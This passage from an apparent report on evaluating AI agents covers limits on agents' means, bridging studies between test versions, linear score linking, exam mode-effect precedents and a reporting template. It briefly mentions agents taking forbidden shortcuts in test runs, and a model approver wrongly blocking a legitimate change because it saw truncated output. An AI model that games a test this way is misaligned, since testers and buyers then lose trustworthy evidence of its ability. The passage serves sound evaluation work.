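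A process check needs the whole record. Im also tried having a model approve each database change before the agent made it. In one episode, the model repeatedly rejected a legitimate change because it could not confirm the order's status. The status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, but the software had given the model only the first 800 characters.

### Whether limits bring back human assumptions

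Someone could object that the specification was meant to stop prescribing how agents do the task, and that its fourth part, a list of limits on means, prescribes it again.

This danger applies to some limits more than others. "Use only the Refund screen" describes how a clerk works, and nobody is worse off if an agent ignores it. "Confirm the customer's identity before paying" protects customers from fraud no matter who pays the refund, and it leaves the agent free to choose how to confirm it. A tester can therefore ask who would be harmed if an agent ignored each limit. If nobody would be, the limit should be removed, unless the claim being tested is about the method, as when OSWorld's users want to know whether an agent can operate a graphical interface without resorting to the terminal.

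Some limits serve a good purpose but are set at a number chosen for people. The shop may have set its $100 threshold assuming that a clerk handles a few dozen refunds a day and would notice something odd. An agent could make the same mistake in thousands of $60 refunds before anyone looked, so the shop might need to limit the total refunded per hour instead.

It can also be unclear whether a requirement still has a purpose. Maintainers reject code partly because people will have to read and change it later. METR thinks it possible but somewhat unlikely that documentation and formatting will matter less once AI systems do most of that work. For now, a project maintained by people has good reason to keep those requirements, and to review them when that changes.

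## Comparing the old and new tests and reporting the result

After rewriting a test, a tester usually has scores from the old version and a pass mark based on them. Comparing new scores with old ones requires a *bridging study*, in which takers who can handle both versions take both. Suppose the office spreadsheet test used to show agents only screenshots, and the new version adds a text list of the controls and cells. The study must measure how much the scores change and whether they change by the same amount for every taker.

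### Designing a bridging study

The test takers should include people and agents from several model families that can read the screenshots. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes the main ways to collect the data. One group can take both versions, which requires fewer takers but lets practice or tiredness affect scores on the second. Two random groups can take one version each, which avoids these effects but requires more takers. A *counterbalanced* design gives everyone both versions but varies the order, so the tester can measure how much the order matters.

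People also remember tasks they have already done, so they need different tasks in each version. If the tester divides the tasks into two matched sets, A and B, four random groups cover every combination:

| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old version, set A | New version, set B |
| 2 | Old version, set B | New version, set A |
| 3 | New version, set A | Old version, set B |
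| 4 | New version, set B | Old version, set A |

A tester can give every task in both versions to an agent that starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. The tester should still alternate the versions over the same few days because, as Lin warns, a provider can update a model without telling anyone. Running each task several times shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

The tester then compares average scores, ranks and pass decisions. A leaderboard can still be valid if every score rises, but not if the order at the top changes. A buyer with a pass mark may not care about the order, but if every score rises, agents that would have failed before could pass.

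### When exams moved from paper to computer

Schools have already made many comparisons like this. In 2015 and 2016, Massachusetts gave the same exam, PARCC, on paper in about half its districts and online in the rest. Backes and Cowan (2018), in *Is the Pen Mightier Than the Keyboard?*, used this split to measure the effect of testing online. According to NCM's *Is the pen mightier than the mouse?* (2018), a summary of their work, students in grades 3 to 8 scored about 0.10 standard deviations lower online in mathematics and 0.25 lower in English. If half the students would pass on paper, a drop of 0.25 standard deviations would mean about 40% pass online.

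Education Week (2018) reports that after a year of online testing, the gap between online and paper scores shrank by half in English and by a third in mathematics, so part of it probably came from students' unfamiliarity with the online format. The weakest readers lost more than other students, so a single correction for everyone would leave their scores too low. Districts chose the format themselves, and those that went online were mostly high-performing, so simply comparing averages would have hidden some of the loss. When Massachusetts later moved a different test online, the gap was very small.

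The OECD's *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study* describes a randomised trial run before most countries switched to computers in the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares 15-year-olds across countries. Within each school, software assigned 23% of students to existing questions on paper, 35% to the same questions on computer, and the rest to new computer questions. In science, students using computers scored about 0.25 standard deviations lower than the paper group in Germany, but only 0.07 lower in Sweden. Without the questions that seemed to work differently on computer, the gap in Germany was still about 0.2.

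Differences on single questions can also cancel out in the total. In *Making sense of mode effects*, a review for the English exam regulator Ofqual, Sweiry (2025) warns that most comparisons cover only whole tests. Sweiry sorts the causes by the stage at which they arise: taking in the information, thinking, entering the answer or revising it. These stages also apply to agents. For example, a text list changes how an agent takes in information, and a tool that undoes mistakes changes how it revises.

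Small design choices may affect scores as much as moving a test from paper to screen. Sweiry describes an experiment in which fourth-graders answered 58.1% of reading questions correctly on paper, 56.9% on a screen that showed one page at a time, and 52.2% on a screen that scrolled. The difference between paper and scrolling was not statistically significant, but a tester who found a similar one could try paging before concluding that computers lower scores.

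### Converting scores

Suppose 20 agents take both versions of the spreadsheet test. They average 62 on the old version and 70 on the new one. The standard deviation is 10 on both, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.95. *Linear linking* converts a new score x to the old scale by matching the averages and the spread:

old equivalent = M_old + (S_old / S_new) × (x − M_new)

M is the average and S the standard deviation for each version. Because S is the same for both versions here, converting a new score to the old scale means subtracting 8 points. A pass mark of 70 on the old version therefore becomes 78 on the new one. If the mark stayed at 70, an agent that scores 74 on the new version would pass, although its score corresponds to 66 on the old version. If the scores follow a bell curve, about four of the 20 agents would reach 70 on the old version and about ten on the new one.

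The average difference of 8 points is an estimate. With 20 independent agents, its 95% interval is about 6.5 to 9.5 points, so the equivalent pass mark could be anywhere from 76.5 to 79.5. The estimate is less certain if several of the agents share a base model.

Even with an exact conversion, some agents would pass one version and fail the other. With a correlation of 0.95, an agent that scores 78 on the new version has only about a 45% chance of reaching 70 on the old one, and an agent that scores 74 has about a 9% chance. Testers should therefore report how many agents near the pass mark get different results on the two versions.

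Whether to change the pass mark depends on why the company chose it. If it chose 70 because agents with that score had proved good enough in the office, moving the mark to 78 keeps the same standard. But if it chose 70 because it wants agents to complete 70% of its tasks, and its office software will provide the text list, the mark should stay at 70 because the new version directly measures the share of tasks they complete.

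Moses reserves *equating* for test versions that measure the same construct under the same conditions and differ only slightly in difficulty, so that their scores are interchangeable. A test with a new input format doesn't meet these requirements. Its linked scores are comparable in a weaker sense, and the report should call them linked rather than equated.

### What a correlation of 0.95 leaves open

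A high correlation between two versions of a test can't show that they are equally difficult, because adding 8 points to every score on one version doesn't change the correlation. It also can't show that they measure the same construct. Among children aged 5 to 12, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, 20 agents that range from very weak to very strong will produce a high correlation between many pairs of tests.

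The correlation would be lower among similar agents. If the tester included only leading agents, whose old scores had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 10, the same scatter would reduce the correlation from 0.95 to about 0.67. A company choosing between leading agents would have to rely on that weaker correlation.

Chance also limits the correlation between the old and new versions. If two sets of runs on the same version correlate at only 0.95, the tester can't expect a higher figure between versions. If they correlate at 0.99 and the figure between versions is clearly lower, the two versions probably differ in some lasting way.

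OECD similarly concluded that PISA's paper and computer modes measure the same constructs, because difficulty on paper correlated 0.94 with difficulty on computer across questions. This shows that the questions that were hard on paper were generally hard on computer too. But if some students did a little worse on every computer question because they were uncomfortable with screens, the order of difficulty would hardly change. Each student also answered the existing questions in only one mode, so the trial can't show directly whether the same students do well in both. OECD's tests of measurement invariance are better evidence, and they found that most of the questions worked alike in the two modes.

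### Agents that cannot take the old version

Testers often rewrite a test because some agents can't take the old version, but those agents can't take part in the bridging study. Suppose an agent that can't read screenshots scores 74 on the new version. The conversion gives it 66 on the old version, but it would score close to zero if it took that version. The 66 is at best an estimate of what it would score if it could read screenshots, and nobody can check that estimate by running the old version.

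The link between two tests' scores can differ from group to group. Moses gives the example of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. The table for converting their scores differed between women and men and between ethnic groups, largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT total but a quarter of the ACT total. Dorans and Holland (2000) introduced measures of how much a link varies between groups in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*. A tester can calculate the link separately for each model family. If the link is a 4-point difference for one family and a 12-point difference for another, the average of 8 is a poor guide to a third. Even if the link is the same for every family that can read screenshots, it may not hold for agents that can't.

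A third test that every agent can take, called an *anchor*, helps a little. Here it could be a set of spreadsheet problems in plain text. If the agent that can't read screenshots does about as well on the anchor as other agents that score 74 on the new version, its score probably reflects similar spreadsheet skill. Using the anchor to estimate how it would have scored on the old version, which it can't take, still requires an assumption.

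In such cases, it is usually better to report only the new score and judge it by how well agents with that score do in the office.

### Evidence from outside the two tests

If the new version measures spreadsheet skill, its scores should correlate strongly with other measures of spreadsheet skill and less with, say, knowledge of film trivia. Lin requires both kinds of evidence for claims about a model's stable patterns of behaviour. The two abilities are hard to separate because stronger models tend to do better at everything. If the new version's scores correlate 0.85 with real spreadsheet work and 0.82 with film trivia across 20 agents, there is little evidence that it measures spreadsheet skill in particular. It would be more informative to give one model extra training on spreadsheets and check whether its score rises much more on the spreadsheet test than on the trivia test.

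For a company about to buy an agent, the most important check is whether the test predicts performance in real use. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of more than 40 experts, lists predicting real-world performance as an area that still needs research. A company can start by giving several agents a month of its own spreadsheet jobs, then checking whether the old or new test better predicted the results. In Massachusetts, paper and online scores predicted students' later grades about equally well, so changing a test's format can apparently raise or lower scores without making them worse predictors.

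Human baselines need new evidence too. If people averaged 80 with screenshots alone, the tester can't assume they would also average 80 with the text list. A 2025 checklist by Wei and colleagues covers the design, collection and reporting of human baselines. At a minimum, a report should state who took part, how the researchers recruited and paid them, how much practice, time and help they had, and how failed attempts were handled. These details can change the result considerably. For instance, ARC-AGI-3's baselines and METR's task times exclude failed attempts.

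Testers also need to say whether the people in the human baseline could use AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many definitions of dangerous or expert-level ability don't specify this. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had studied how AI affects people's performance. The researchers described baselines that shift as AI tools improve and people get better at using them. Testers should therefore report when they measured the baseline, and decide whether to allow AI based on the claim they want to make. Comparing an agent with an unaided person means banning AI, while comparing it with an employee who already uses AI at work means allowing the employee's usual tools.

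### Whether to mark scores from changed conditions

People long disputed whether score reports for college admissions tests should show that a candidate had unusual conditions. About 2% of the two million students who took the SAT each year received accommodations, usually extra time, and an asterisk on their scores told colleges that the conditions were "nonstandard" (Los Angeles Times' *Extra Time Given for SAT Testing Will No Longer Be Noted*). Mark Breimhorst, who has no hands, had asked for extra time on the business school admissions test. He sued the Educational Testing Service for marking scores this way, which is known as *flagging*. Disability Rights Advocates' *Breimhorst v. ETS* says that the judge called the flag a "scarlet letter", and argues that it discouraged students from asking for help.

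The settlement led to an expert panel on the SAT. *The Flagging Test Scores of Individuals with Disabilities* (Gregg, Mather and colleagues, 2002) explains why the panel's majority wanted to end flagging. Students with disabilities who first took the SAT under standard limits and later with extra time gained 45 points on the verbal section and 38 on mathematics. Other students who took it twice under standard limits gained 13 and 12. The majority concluded that extra time measured more accurately what students with disabilities could do.

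That comparison leaves out what other students would have gained with more time. The majority report cites a separate study that estimates this gain at 5 to 10 points for verbal and 20 for mathematics. Adding those figures to the ordinary gains gives roughly 18 to 23 points for verbal and 32 for mathematics. The evidence that extra time helped students with disabilities more is therefore much stronger for verbal than for mathematics.

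The majority also looked at how well scores predicted first-year college grades. Scores earned with extra time predicted grades almost exactly for women with learning disabilities and somewhat overpredicted them for men with learning disabilities. Standard SAT scores overpredicted the grades of African-American men by about as much, but those scores were not flagged. Gregg and colleagues therefore argued that the flag marked a group of people rather than an unreliable kind of score.

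In 2003, the College Board, which owns the SAT, stopped flagging scores earned with extra time. The ACT adopted the same policy, according to Education Next's *Disabling the SAT*. The Law School Admission Council flagged such scores on the LSAT until 2014, when it agreed to stop in a settlement with the US Department of Justice and the state of California.

Critics thought colleges had lost information they needed. In a commentary in Education Week (2008), a lawyer for schools complained that unflagged scores mixed "apples and oranges". The lawyer proposed bringing back flags, or letting any student choose to test under nonstandard conditions and receive a flagged score. People surveyed for *The Impact of Flagging on the Admission Process* (Mandinach, Laitusis and Camara, 2002) worried that some students without disabilities were getting diagnoses to gain extra time.

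Both sides had a reasonable case, because a flag can help a college interpret a score but can also reveal a student's disability. This conflict mostly disappears for software. Noting that an agent received a text list doesn't expose anyone's medical history or stop the agent from asking for help it needs. The buyer needs to know about the list to provide it in the office. A developer might prefer to omit the note, but a commercial interest in hiding test conditions deserves much less protection than a student's privacy.

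The panel's argument about singling out a group still partly applies. Marking only custom setups as "nonstandard" implies that the default harness is neutral, when it may suit certain models. It is fairer to state the conditions for every score, as ARC Prize does for its two harnesses. They should be stated in words, because an asterisk shows only that something was different.

People in a human baseline keep their right to privacy. If only ten people took part, reporting that one used a screen reader could identify that person. The tester can report that accommodations were available without saying who used them.

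### A reporting template

The example entries below continue the spreadsheet case, with invented results.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can complete office spreadsheet tasks when it has a text list of what is on the screen. The score does not cover finding things in screenshots. |
| Test version and dates | Version 2, run from 2 to 6 November 2026 |
| Changes from the last version | Added the text list. Tasks and scoring are the same. |
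| System | Exact model version and settings, harness, tools, memory, full prompts |
| Limits | One attempt per task, at most $0.50 of computation |
| Score | 74 out of 100, averaged over five runs of 100 tasks, with a 95% interval |
| Excluded or doubtful runs | Number that hit a limit, took a forbidden shortcut or failed because of a fault in the test |
| Scoring | A program checks the final workbook. Two people checked a sample, and their rate of agreement with it is given. |
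| Link to version 1 | Corresponds to 66, based on 20 agents that took both versions. Not checked for agents that cannot read screenshots. |
| Decision | Fail. The pass mark is 78, equivalent to 70 on version 1. |
| Human baseline | 40 paid office workers without AI help, 30 minutes per task, failures included, tested in October 2026 |
| Evidence from real use | Results on one month of office jobs, or "none yet" |

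Testers should also keep the raw outputs, as Lin recommends, so that others can rescore them if the answer key turns out to be wrong. When a test includes secret material, such as unpublished tasks, an independent reviewer can check the records in place of the public.

The line for real use will often be "none yet". It is still worth keeping in the report, because without it a reader may assume that someone has checked.

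### Keeping, repairing, splitting or retiring a test

| Decision | When to choose it | What to do with old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The agents can meet every demand of the procedure, and removing suspected barriers doesn't change the decisions | Continue to use them |
| Repair | The claim is still useful, and the fault lies in particular tasks, conditions or scoring rules | Convert them only for kinds of takers that the bridging study covered |
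| Split | People use one score for two claims that need different conditions | Assign them to the claim whose conditions they met |
| Retire | Nobody needs the claim, the repaired test still fails to predict what it should, or nearly every taker gets full marks | Leave them on record, with the reason for stopping |

The tester should set the thresholds before the bridging study. For example, the tester might decide to stop using the old pass mark if more than two of 20 agents switch between pass and fail after conversion. If the tester waits until the results are in, developers whose agents did well on the old test will have an obvious reason to defend it.

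Splitting is the right choice for a test like OSWorld, because people use its scores to make claims about both office work and interface skill. Averaging the two results would hide the information each buyer needs. Sometimes it is enough to rename what the test measures, as Lin suggests for constructs that fail validation. For example, a questionnaire that doesn't predict how guarded a model is could still measure the model's "self-described guardedness".

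Repeated repairs weaken the link to the original test. If each link has an error of about 1.5 points in either direction, and the errors are independent, four successive links have a combined error of about 3 points. Testers can limit this error by comparing each new version with two or three older ones. Moses reports that researchers have studied this approach for the SAT. Testers should also repeat the bridging study when a new generation of models arrives, since the Massachusetts gap shrank within a year as students got used to the computers.

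Retiring a test for agents needn't affect its use for people, just as the pedal test still works for cars that have pedals.
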